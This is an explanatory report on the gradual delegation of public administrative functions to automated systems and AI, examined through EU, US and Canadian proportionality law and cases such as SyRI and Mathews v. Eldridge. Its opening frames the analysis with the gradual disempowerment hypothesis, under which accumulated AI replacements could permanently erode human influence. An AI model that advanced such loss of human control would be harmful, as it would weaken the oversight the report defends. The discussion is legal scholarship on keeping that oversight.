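# How efficiency arguments widen the delegation of public functions to AI, step by step

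## What it means to hand a public function to a machine in small steps

Public functions are tasks that the state performs with legal authority over people, such as granting a benefit, assessing a tax or refusing a visa. Public authorities in many countries use software to help with these tasks. An automated decision system is software that sorts or scores cases, recommends decisions or makes them. An authority delegates a task when it lets such a system do all or part of what an official used to do, even if an official is still the legal decision-maker.

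Public functions are mostly delegated to AI one step at a time, and each step is usually defended on the grounds that it saves money or staff, shortens delays or catches more fraud. Where a step limits people's rights, a court may apply the proportionality test, which requires, among other things, that the gain justify the harm to the individual. Some writers on AI worry about the combined effect of many such steps. Under their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, many small replacements of people by AI could end in a permanent loss of human influence over society. This assumes that the steps accumulate. Each step may make the next easier and be hard to undo, or agencies may abandon AI systems about as readily as they adopt them.

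### The tasks inside one claim

A woman whose employer has cut her hours applies for housing benefit. Someone at the agency takes in her form and payslips (intake) and compares the income she states with the tax records (checking). The claim then goes on a routine, urgent or doubtful pile (sorting). An official works out whether she qualifies (judging). Often that is arithmetic, but the official may also have to decide whether she lives alone if her brother sleeps at the flat four nights a week. The agency writes to her with the amount and the reasons (notifying), and if she objects, a different official should look at the case afresh (hearing an appeal).

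Software can take over any of these tasks without the others, so "the agency uses AI" is a nearly useless description. The scale below ranks the possibilities by how much of the outcome the system determines.

| Rung | What the system does | What that means for the housing claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves or summarises | It fetches her tax record or condenses her letters. An official does the rest. |
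| 2 | Sorts cases by risk or priority | It marks the claim as routine or doubtful, which affects who looks at it and how hard. |
| 3 | Recommends an outcome | It proposes a refusal. An official accepts or rejects the proposal. |
| 4 | Decides favourable or simple cases alone | It grants the claim if nothing looks out of order and passes the rest to an official. |
| 5 | Decides adverse cases alone | It refuses or cuts the benefit. An official sees the file only if she objects. |

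A high rung does not require advanced software. Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, cites speed cameras that automatically send out tickets as a rare example of automation from start to finish. These cameras are on rung 5, although their technology is quite simple. A language model that summarizes an interview is far more sophisticated, but it is on rung 1.

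Immigration offices offer examples from the middle of the scale. Britain's scheme for EU residents who wanted to stay after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023. Palmiotto (2024) reports in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that the scheme's software sent more complex files to more senior caseworkers, which is sorting (rung 2). Norway's immigration directorate lets software grant clear applications for family residence and citizenship, while caseworkers handle the rest (rung 4). The rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, follow the same pattern. The system issues the authorisation if its checks find nothing, and only a human can refuse it.

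A system low on the scale can still cause harm. In 2019 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began using a tool that rates couples green or red to find sham marriages. The tool does not refuse anyone, but a red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the couple could marry.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

A system of fixed rules follows instructions that a person wrote, such as to pay a set amount if income is below one threshold and rent is above another. In principle, anyone with access can trace how it reached a result, but in practice this is not always possible. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe two large Dutch systems that had been added to over many years, and not even the IT experts could isolate their decision rules.

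A statistical model gets its rule from data. In Hofmann's example, developers give the software the characteristics of past visa applicants and the decision to grant or refuse each visa. The software calculates numerical weights that link the characteristics to the decisions, then applies those weights to new applicants. Nobody has to write an if-then rule, but this makes it harder to explain why a particular applicant was granted or refused a visa.

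Language models are statistical models too. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The resulting system takes in and produces ordinary writing, so an agency can give it a letter or a medical report without first converting it into form fields. Austria's employment service paid €300,000 for a chatbot based on ChatGPT that answered jobseekers' questions but did not decide claims. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* reports that the chatbot pointed women to gender studies and men to IT.

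The example of the brother on the sofa shows how these types differ. For a fixed-rule system, someone must define "living alone" in advance, for example as having a guest on no more than three nights a week. The system then only counts nights, because its designers have already made the judgement. A statistical model could estimate from thousands of old files how officials would have ruled on a household like hers, even if nobody had ever defined the term. A language model could read her explanation and draft an answer with reasons. Only statistical and language models can take over a task that needs judgement, in the sense that they produce an answer where nobody has written a rule. That answer may be bad. A model that learned from past decisions also learned their mistakes, and the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its conclusion.

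Fixed rules can still end up where judgement used to be. For that, someone has to take the judgement out of the law first.

### Where the discretion goes

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a particular case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the standard account of how computers affect it, and its main example is the Dutch office for student grants.

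Officials there once knew many of their students personally and had a great deal of leeway. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s the officers' work had shrunk largely to accepting or rejecting what the computer proposed, which in practice meant pressing a button. The arrangement was formally on rung 3 but worked more like rung 5. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. Form processors replaced the officers, the computer made the decisions, and students reached a human assessor only by filing an objection. About ten years later, students were increasingly entering their own data, and the form processors began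 to disappear too.

The Netherlands automated traffic fines in fewer steps. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and if the officer didn't, a prosecutor and then a judge could still consider the circumstances. Then the country moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built one large information system around them. Cameras record the plate and computers send a fixed fine. Before the change, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law did not permit this.

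Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in such agencies moves to the people who design the systems. Programmers cannot leave a statute's vague terms vague, so designers and legal staff choose the definitions. They also decide which databases to connect. Their choices apply to every case at once, whereas an official's choice applied to one. For student travel expenses, the designers built in a reading of the law that an administrative court later rejected. Politicians had approved the budgets and the amended regulations along the way, but there was no explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable.

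There were real gains. Software does not check who came by car, and research that the two authors cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. The same research found that most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It matters most on rungs 1 to 3, where the official is supposed to be the safeguard.

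The extent of the move is open to dispute. Zouridis and colleagues cite later work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff keep some discretion and that computers hide it more than they shift it. Officials can still influence what they enter into the system, for instance. The theory also concerns large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and does not apply generally to schools, courts or social work. But the 2020 update adds that, within those agencies, software now also picks which cases reach a human, so officials use their remaining discretion only on cases the software has selected.

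### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known European limit on delegation is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It generally prohibits decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

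A benefits agency has to rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, since a claimant has no contract with the state and is hardly free to withhold consent. A parliament can therefore authorise a system on rung 5, provided the statute itself contains suitable safeguards. Favourable decisions need a legal basis too. Palmiotto, following other scholars, infers that Article 22 covers automatic approvals (rung 4) because, unlike the parallel provision for law enforcement, it does not mention "adverse" effects.

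The article's scope depends largely on the word "solely", which official guidelines read as the absence of meaningful human intervention. The human must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data, so someone who just approves the machine's output does not count. If an official meets that standard, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the prohibition and its special safeguards no longer apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. Systems that "only assist" an official can therefore fall outside the article. This limit has a rationale, since the drafters feared that people would abdicate responsibility to machines, and a rule that covered every tool an official consults would also cover spreadsheets. Palmiotto objects that most of the systems in her field, migration and asylum, split up the decision without replacing the human, and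 can still do serious damage. The sham marriage tool is one of these systems.

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the gap somewhat. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks relied on when they refused loans, though the banks formally made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision because it played a "determining role" in the outcome. An official on rung 3 who always follows the recommendation seems to be in the same position as the bank. But Palmiotto considers the SCHUFA case easy, since the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, and she expects more difficulty with officials who follow the machine often but not always.

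Another EU law, the AI Act, covers some assisting systems. It lists tools that assess eligibility for welfare benefits among its high-risk uses, and its requirements for them include human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or reject the output. Software that only assigns files to caseworkers is not on the list. The European Commission thought staff could simply redirect a file sent to the wrong desk.

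Article 22 may itself change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, not yet law, called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that it would move away from the general ban. The member states also resisted, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that their first compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but loosens the contract exception, so that a firm could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would affect banks far more than benefits offices. The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,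 expects Parliament to agree its own in February.

### The ratchet hypothesis

A ratchet is a process in which steps in one direction are easy and steps back are rare or much harder. The hypothesis that delegation works this way combines two claims, one about each direction, and either could be false while the other holds.

Handing over a function in small steps means, in part, that later steps rely on earlier ones. An agency moves up a rung because an earlier step gave it something it can use, such as clean data, fixed categories, a smaller staff or an amended statute. Agencies that reach rung 4 or 5 without taking the earlier steps would count against this, and so would cases where the earlier system contributed nothing to the later one.

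The other claim is that reversals are rarer or cost more than advances. An advance is either a move up the scale or function creep, which is the spread of a system or its data beyond the approved use. A reversal is a lasting move down the scale, with officials doing the work again. A pause does not count as a reversal, nor does replacing one risk score with another. The claim fails if reversals are about as common as advances and cost no more.

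An agency could delegate more to AI year after year simply because software gets cheaper, so a long run of such steps would not establish a ratchet, in which each step helps bring about the next. The sample of known cases is also skewed, because scandals and court cases leave records, while an office that quietly drops a disappointing tool may leave none.

The Dutch student grants show how one step of automation can lead to the next. To let the computer print decisions, the agency had to sort them into categories. Officials could then assess more and more cases by a standard method. Once they did, the agency knew exactly what information it needed and could standardise the form. Bovens and Zouridis generalise this into a loop in which new systems create pressure to centralise and formalise, which in turn favours more systems. They add that the loop depends on a coalition of legal experts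 and system designers, backed by efficiency-minded managers. In the mid-1990s, when students were complaining and staff found the work dull, the agency responded with a redesign that added more automation. Traffic fines fit this pattern less well. The police and prosecutors had already computerised their records, but a statute made the decisive change all at once.

Some early evidence on how hard it is to go back comes from efforts to correct errors. A Danish system misapplied a rule that ties full welfare benefits to hours worked, and AlgorithmWatch reports that municipalities then had to check every case by hand, which took thirty minutes to three hours per case. Zouridis and colleagues found that in linked Dutch systems staff sometimes could not delete a withdrawn decision and could only attach a note that it was wrong, while other agencies were already using the data. Withdrawing a whole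 system might be harder than correcting its errors, or much easier if the old procedure and the people who knew it are still there.

Some of these systems handle most of an agency's work. In 2014, computers made 77% of decisions in the Dutch child benefit scheme, which had just under two million claimants. A study from 2015 and 2016 estimated that computers also handled about 90% of the country's 11 million annual income tax returns. Officials handled the rest, mainly cases of possible fraud and, for child benefit, families with ties abroad. These figures are a decade old and come from two schemes that suit fixed rules unusually well, so they are a poor guide to governments in general. They also predate any official use of language models.

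## How proportionality tests count efficiency

A claimant who thinks an agency has delegated too much of her case to software can ask a court to review the delegation. In Europe, judges often apply the proportionality test. The agency's savings can matter at every stage of the test, so the outcome depends a good deal on how the judges count them.

Two European courts shape the test. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg applies EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

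### The four stages

Descriptions of the test vary a little. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Jurisprudence* (Barański and Mirosławski, 2025) cites a four-stage version, in which the measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for that aim, be necessary, and have benefits that justify the burden on the individual.

Governments can nearly always name an aim that qualifies. Article 8(2) of the Convention permits interference with private life in the interests of, among other things, the "economic well-being of the country", and a Dutch court accepted this aim in 2020 when it judged the fraud detection system SyRI. The Convention dates from 1950, when the welfare state was already growing, and De Hert (2024) argues in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities* that its drafters worded the rights to keep ambitious state programmes possible. Article 23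 of the GDPR similarly lets states restrict data protection rights for budgetary, tax and social security reasons, among others, as Warthon (2024) explains in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which Ferrari Zumbini cites as a prime example in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, goes further by requiring public authorities to use AI to increase efficiency and shorten procedures.

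Suitability is easy to show if the aim is to save money, since any software that replaces paid hours does that. It is harder to show if the aim is to catch cheats, because the tool must then be able to identify them. Britain's Home Office relied on an American test provider's voice recognition software to find people who had cheated in the TOEIC English exam. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) reports that the Home Office never directly examined whether the technology was suitable, and that thousands of people were wrongly made to leave the country.

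At the necessity stage, a court considers whether a gentler measure would have been enough. De Hert gives the usual academic formula, that there must be no alternative that is less restrictive but equally effective. Much depends on how "effective" is defined. An official who phones the housing claimant about her brother is gentler than a program that refuses her at once, but also slower and more expensive. The official may well be as effective as the program if effectiveness means reaching correct decisions, but no human process will match the software if it means clearing the most claims on a fixed budget. Under the second definition, the court rejects the gentler alternative before anyone has weighed the claimant's interests, so an agency that gets to define effectiveness as throughput will very likely pass the necessity test.

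The last step is balancing, where the Strasbourg court does most of its analysis. One method, which Barański and Mirosławski call interest balancing, is close to cost-benefit analysis. They prefer a more contextual approach that takes account of unequal power, such as that between employers and employees in workplace monitoring, the subject they study. Agencies and benefit claimants are similarly unequal. National authorities also have some leeway, known as the margin of appreciation, which is wider where European states have no common approach.

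In practice, De Hert finds, judges often reason without a strict structure, and the openness of the test lets them bring in preferences that often favour the state. He contrasts this with the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that rights are trumps and that society should accept some loss of efficiency to respect them. Dworkin would not have balanced a right against the general interest, although he allowed exceptions, such as to prevent a catastrophe or secure a clear and major benefit. An agency's ordinary savings would not count on his view, but they do in European law, where the dispute is over how much weight to give them.

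### Huber and the central register

Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent, moved to Germany in 1996, and the authorities entered him in the Central Register of Foreign Nationals. About 7,700 district registers cover all residents of Germany, but the central register covers only foreigners. It held further details about Huber, such as his residence status and when he entered and left the country. In 2000 he asked the authorities to delete his data, and they refused. A court in Cologne sided with him, holding that handling residence cases swiftly could not justify the register. On appeal, a higher German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether "administrative simplification" could justify it.

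In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that a central register of foreign nationals is necessary only if it contains just the data that the authorities need to apply residence law, and if centralising the data enables them to apply that law more effectively. The court left the German judges to determine whether the register met these conditions.

The court treated greater effectiveness as part of what makes a measure necessary. It was prepared to assume that the district registers already held everything the authorities needed, but said a central register could still be necessary if it improved the application of the law. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the court, had used a stricter test. The case summary *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)* quotes him as saying that the authority must show its measure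 to be the least restrictive way to achieve the aim.

How much these formulas differ depends on what "more effectively" means. If speed is enough, almost any central system would pass, because looking someone up in one database is nearly always quicker than writing to one of 7,700 offices. A narrower reading fits the court's wording better, since the court referred to the application of the law and did not adopt the phrase "administrative simplification". On that reading, a register that saves clerks typing without improving any residence decision would not obviously qualify. Still, the court did not say how large the improvement must be, so a national judge inclined to help the agency has room to do so.

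Germany lost on the register's other uses. It had also used the register for statistics, but the court held that anonymous data was enough for that purpose. The court found that using the register to fight crime was discriminatory, because Germans also commit crimes and the register did not cover them. This part of the judgment may matter more for function creep than the definition of necessity, because it requires an authority to justify each use of the data separately.

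In later cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union refers to strict necessity. One concerned a Lithuanian law under which a commission published online the private interests that heads of publicly funded bodies had declared. The court accepted that fighting corruption was a legitimate aim, but repeated that limits on privacy and data protection may go only as far as is strictly necessary. Its press release *La législation lituanienne prévoyant la divulgation en ligne d'une partie des données* (2022) reports that it found the online disclosure of part of the data contrary to EU law. The Lithuanian judges who referred the case had thought it sufficient for official bodies to receive and monitor the declarations. That presumably takes more staff time than publishing them, so the strict necessity test can require a state to use a less efficient method.

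### Savings as the only reason

Judges outside Europe have also refused to treat savings of time or money as decisive. In *Singh v Minister of Employment and Immigration*, the Supreme Court of Canada (1985) considered how a board reviewed refused claims for refugee status. The board read a written application and granted a hearing only if it thought the claim would probably succeed. Applicants had to show that the minister was wrong while knowing little of the minister's case.

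Justice Bertha Wilson wrote that fundamental justice requires an oral hearing if a claim depends on whether the person is telling the truth. She granted that the authorities could save "considerable time and money" by ignoring such principles, but the online textbook Thinking Government quotes her as saying that this argument "misses the point". She wrote for three of the six judges. The other three reached the same result under an older statute, so her remark on cost is less authoritative than it sounds.

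Wilson also complained that the government had presented little factual material to show that its limits on the claimants' rights were reasonable. A better prepared government would have brought figures on backlogs and waiting times. Governments usually argue that savings shorten the queue or free staff for difficult cases, so a rule that saving money alone cannot justify a limit on rights does little to stop them.

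### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts weigh similar considerations when deciding how much procedure constitutional due process requires. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments, because a poor person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court considered whether the same rule applied to disability benefits.

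Eldridge had received these benefits for chronic anxiety and a bad back, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. A state agency concluded from medical evidence that he could work again, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing only after they stopped.

The court named three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the "fiscal and administrative burdens" of those safeguards. The American test therefore counts efficiency as a separate consideration.

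All three factors went against Eldridge. The court found his interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits are not based on need, although it acknowledged that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. It thought an oral hearing would add little, because these cases depend mostly on doctors' reports. The parties disagreed about how often the agency's decisions were reversed on review, with figures ranging from 58.6% of appealed reconsiderations to 3.3% overall, and the court treated none of them as decisive. Estimates of the cost of more hearings also varied widely, and the court adopted none of them. It relied instead on experience, which suggested that the cost "would not be insubstantial".

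The Court added that financial cost alone was not "a controlling weight". But it didn't need to be, because little weighed in Eldridge's favour. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23* (1976) summarised the result as the burdens of a prior hearing outweighing its benefits. Justice Brennan, who dissented, called it speculative to say that Eldridge suffered only a limited loss. There were indications that, because the payments had stopped, the family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

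The court in *Mathews* wrote no formula, but its comparison can be written as an inequality. A safeguard is worth having if *e* × *h* > *c*, where *e* is the number of wrong decisions it prevents, *h* is the harm each would do, and *c* is the cost of the safeguard. European judges are supposed to look for a less restrictive alternative before they reach the final balance. The *Mathews* test has no such stage, and courts weigh cost from the start.

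### Four checks, removed one at a time

An invented example shows how much the method of counting can matter. Suppose an agency's software produces 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Four officials check the decisions independently, one after another, and each catches half of the errors that reach them. On average, 62.5 errors a year get through. The agency then removes the checks one by one, saving the same amount each time.

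| Checks left | Errors that get through | Errors the step adds | Rule: no worse in ratio than the last step | Rule: at most 300 extra errors per step | Rule: at most 200 errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 125 | 62.5 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | 250 | 125 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 500 | 250 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

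Each removal doubles the errors. If a court accepts the first doubling and then allows any step that multiplies errors by no more than the step before, it will allow all four removals, and the agency will make sixteen times as many errors as it did at the start. A limit of 300 extra errors per step blocks only the last removal. The agency can get around that limit by removing the last check from half the files this year and the other half next year, since each change adds only 250 errors. Splitting a step does not get around the cap of 200, because that cap applies to the total.

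It may still be reasonable for the agency to do without the fourth check, which catches 62.5 errors for the same money that buys 500 from the first. Real checks are also unlikely to be independent or to catch a steady half of the errors, and removing one that catches nothing does no harm. Judging one step at a time can work too, if the court counts the errors themselves and not the ratio. A court that accepts up to 200 additional wrong decisions for the saving from one check would then allow two removals and block the third, which adds 250. The danger is in treating whatever the agency did last year as normal.

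### The moving baseline

Court procedure encourages judges to do this. A claimant sues over a law or decision that affects her now, and the obvious comparison is with the rules just before the latest change. By then the earlier removals are part of how the agency normally works, and nobody in the courtroom has a reason to bring them up.

This objection applies less to *Mathews*, because its factors cover the procedure as it stands and what another safeguard would add. Once all the checks have gone, a claimant can argue that restoring a single check would prevent 500 errors. Her case is stronger then than it would have been at any earlier point. It might still fail, because the Supreme Court also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who had designed the procedure.

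At the necessity stage, the less restrictive alternative before a removal is to keep an official who is already in post and knows the files. Some years later, it is to recruit and train someone new. The same human check then costs more, so a court that includes cost in effectiveness will be more likely to find that it is not equally effective. If judges reason like this, the test itself could help make removals hard to reverse.

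German constitutional law partly answers this with the doctrine of cumulative interference, which holds that measures that are each acceptable may together burden a person too much. The Federal Constitutional Court applied it in 2005 to a suspect whom investigators had tracked by GPS while also watching him in other ways. It required the authorities to coordinate their measures, because together they could amount to total surveillance, which the constitution forbids. In 2010 the court struck down a law on storing telephone and internet traffic data. It added that the legislature should be more reluctant to create new data collections in light of the combined effect of those that already existed.

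A court that applied this idea to the invented agency would compare the process left after the fourth removal with the original process, which had four checks. The chance that a claimant receives a wrong decision that nobody corrects has risen from about 0.3% to 5%. A claimant who applies after the last removal still bears the effect of all four.

The doctrine fits the agency's case imperfectly. The surveillance cases concern things the state did to people, whereas the agency has stopped doing something for them, so a judge would first have to accept that removing a safeguard interferes with a right. The doctrine also sets no cap, so judges who look at the total still have to decide where the cap should be. In the 2005 case, the court looked at the total and upheld the tracking anyway.

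### Harm beyond the individual case

Menéndez González and Syrrakos have broader doubts about proportionality. They argue that monetary efficiency has stretched the idea of a legitimate aim so far that efficiency begins to look like a public value in itself. In their view, legislation often reinforces this, and claims that a technology is effective often come from the industry that sells it. They also wonder whether the test helps to legitimise invasive systems, since an authority can make a system seem proportionate by adding some safeguards, even though the system may still destroy the essence of the right.

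Menéndez González and Syrrakos also object that courts traditionally look at the burden on an individual when the authority adopts the measure. A system that covers a whole population can harm a group, such as refugees, in ways that no single member can easily demonstrate. In *Bridges*, a British case on police use of live facial recognition, critics said that the Court of Appeal had ignored such collective harm, although the police lost on other grounds. The technology may also change after the judgment, so Menéndez González and Syrrakos consider monitoring after deployment necessary.

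Their piece is a short blog post and names hardly any judgments in which savings outweighed a right, so it does not establish a trend. *Huber* fits such a trend rather badly, because the court restricted what Germany could do with the register. Nikka's (2025) study of Swedish criminal law, *Exploring Punitiveness, Exploiting Proportionality*, gives some indirect support. Nikka argues that appeals to proportionality between crime and punishment have helped legitimise an increasingly punitive policy. That is a different principle with the same name, but the study shows that governments can use the language of proportionality to expand their powers as well as limit them.

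Efficiency can come up again once a system is running. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that concern them. Warthon explains that governments may restrict this right to spare officials an excessive burden or to stop people from gaming the system. An agency could therefore save money by automating its decisions and save more by not explaining them. Warthon's remedy is proportionality itself, which requires the authority to justify the restriction to the people it affects. She draws on a judgment about airline passenger data in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people need an opportunity to review the grounds for a decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them.

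*Discretion, automation, and proportionality* (Enqvist and Naarttijärvi, 2023) distinguishes four points at which proportionality matters: legislation, the system, the individual decision and later review. In the housing case, parliament would consider whether to automate such decisions, and the designers would consider whether a limit of three nights a week for guests is fair. An official would then consider whether refusing this woman is proportionate, and a reviewer would later check whether it was. Even if the legislation and the system were judged proportionate, the system could still produce a disproportionate refusal, for instance because nobody considered that a guest might be a brother with nowhere else to sleep.

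Enqvist and Naarttijärvi conclude that proportionality should be another reason to keep human oversight. They expect more of this oversight than lawyers usually mean by a "human in the loop", because the person must understand the context and check that the outcome itself is proportionate. That takes time, so an agency that accepts their view loses some of its savings. Their view also assumes that human checkers catch disproportionate outcomes, which is an empirical question.

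### Delay is a harm too

Faster decisions can benefit claimants too, though critics tend to describe efficiency as helping the state at the claimant's expense. A woman who is entitled to housing benefit has a right to it now, and she has to find the rent elsewhere for each week she waits. The European Convention guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. In *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), the Strasbourg court applied this to a dispute over a disability allowance and found that the proceedings had taken too long. The EU Charter's right to good administration likewise includes a right to have EU institutions handle one's affairs within a reasonable time. In *Mathews*, the US Supreme Court described the fundamental requirement of due process as an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", a standard that a careful decision fails to meet if it comes after the claimant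 has been evicted.

Counting delay as a harm changes the assessment of the invented agency. Suppose each check takes two weeks. Removing the first check spares 20,000 households a two-week wait and adds 62.5 wrong decisions, so 320 households gain for each one that loses. Removing the last check spares the same households another two weeks, but only 40 gain for each one that loses. A claimant who did not know whether she would gain or lose might well accept removing the first check. She might even accept removing the last if appeals were quick and errors easy to correct.

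Money that an agency spends on checks cannot go to benefits. The Supreme Court noted in *Mathews* that the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled to benefits may in the end fall on those who are. Human handling also has faults, as in the case of the Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car. Ferrari Zumbini reports that public authorities regard AI as a key factor in good administration because it handles large volumes quickly and can reduce subjective bias. On this view, a court that treats efficiency only as the state's interest overlooks much of what claimants could gain from it.

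But good administration involves more than speed. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) insist in *Evolving AI-based automation* that its basic legal requirements stay the same regardless of how the technology develops. Röhl's *Automated decision-making and good administration* identifies six values that automation affects, including carefulness, responsiveness and respect for individual rights. He finds that risks to these values can be expected wherever authorities automate decisions, but that managers have to work to achieve the benefits. In his case studies of four Danish policy areas, including tax and the labour market, authorities struggled to achieve them.

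The defence is therefore strongest where the agency can show that waiting times fell and that the savings did not simply go back to the treasury. It is weaker if the government caused the delay, for example by cutting staff and later using the resulting queue to justify the software. The defence also supports automating approvals better than automating refusals, because most of the benefit of speed goes to people whose claims the agency approves. A system that grants clear cases without an official and leaves refusals to officials (rung 4) can provide much of that benefit. An agency that wants to automate refusals as well (rung 5) then has to explain why this gentler alternative would not work about as well.

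## The Netherlands: a court stops one fraud detection system

In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), a system the government used to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. SyRI picked out people for agencies to investigate, which is sorting (rung 2), but it did not refuse anyone a benefit. The judges had to decide whether fighting fraud could justify this intrusion into private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

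### From water bills to a statute

Dutch agencies were linking their files long before SyRI had a legal basis. The Hague District Court traced this history in its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). In 2003 the authorities responsible for benefits, taxes and labour law agreed to form joint intervention teams under a national steering group, the LSI. In 2005 the Waterproof project compared water consumption with the declared living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Very low water use in a claimant's home may mean that the claimant actually lives with someone else.

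The data protection authority criticised how the project linked records. In response, government investigators built a closed environment, the "black box", where they linked files and developed risk profiles until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014 the teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of them with SyRI or its precursors. Parliament gave the system a legal basis from January 2014, on the argument that it would make checks efficient and effective. It did so despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, as AlgorithmWatch reports in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020).

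This is a fairly clear case of one step preparing the next. The teams already had the technique, the partners and years of practice, and the statute authorised what they were doing.

### How SyRI picked people out

To start a project, two or more agencies had to apply to the minister of social affairs. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions, benefits and past fines. A foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the coded data through a risk model.

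The model gave points for each risk indicator, and more for rarer ones. The indicators were secret, but the government had offered a few examples, such as a bank balance that grows exponentially in a year or renting several lock-up garages. To use invented numbers, if the cut-off were 10, a claimant with 7 points for the bank balance and 4 for the garages would exceed it, although neither indicator would be enough alone.

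The foundation then decoded the records above the cut-off and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false hits and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent the agencies a risk report on each of these people. A report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person that it existed. An agency could not penalise someone based on the report alone, so officials still had to investigate and decide.

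### What the court accepted

Several civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They won, but the court agreed with the government on many of the points that matter for efficiency.

The court accepted the law's aim of fighting fraud and agreed that there was a pressing social need for it. It relied on figures the claimants had not contested, which put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. These figures don't show how much of the problem SyRI could solve. The claimants argued that the projects had produced nothing. A few months earlier, DutchNews.nl (2019) had relayed a newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in four of the areas where agencies had used it.

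The court replied that Strasbourg case law does not require a state to show beforehand that its instrument works. It was enough that SyRI was not unsuitable. The claimants had also proposed a less intrusive alternative, demanding better proof when people apply so that fewer cases need investigation later. The court rejected this because they had not supplied enough facts to show that such checks would be sufficient.

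So the claimants had to show that their alternative was effective, while the state did not have to show that SyRI was. This is partly defensible, since nobody can prove the results of a new tool before using it, and courts give governments some leeway in economic policy. But the teams had completed about twenty projects with SyRI or its precursors before the law took effect, and a court could reasonably have asked what they had found.

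### Why the law failed

The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to it, so the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree or see how the inspectorate had validated the indicators. The law would also have permitted self-learning models. People had no realistic way to contest a risk report about them, and those without a report could not tell whether the agencies had handled their data properly.

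The court was also concerned about discrimination. Agencies had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and it processed so much data that it might make links based on poverty or a migration background. The state pointed to the analysts who removed false hits. The court found this human check insufficient, mainly because the final selection was not public either. It did not examine how many errors the analysts caught.

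The other main defect was the lack of independent review before a project began. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, but nobody outside the project assessed the combined data. The steering group could only advise, and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process. This concern resembles the German one about cumulative interference.

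### What a better drafted law could keep

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, but said that risk profiling by supervisory authorities does not in itself violate Article 8. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had allowed agencies to link a limited set of data and select people by objective criteria. A secret model might still be lawful if an independent body audited it confidentially, because the court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other safeguards to compensate for it.

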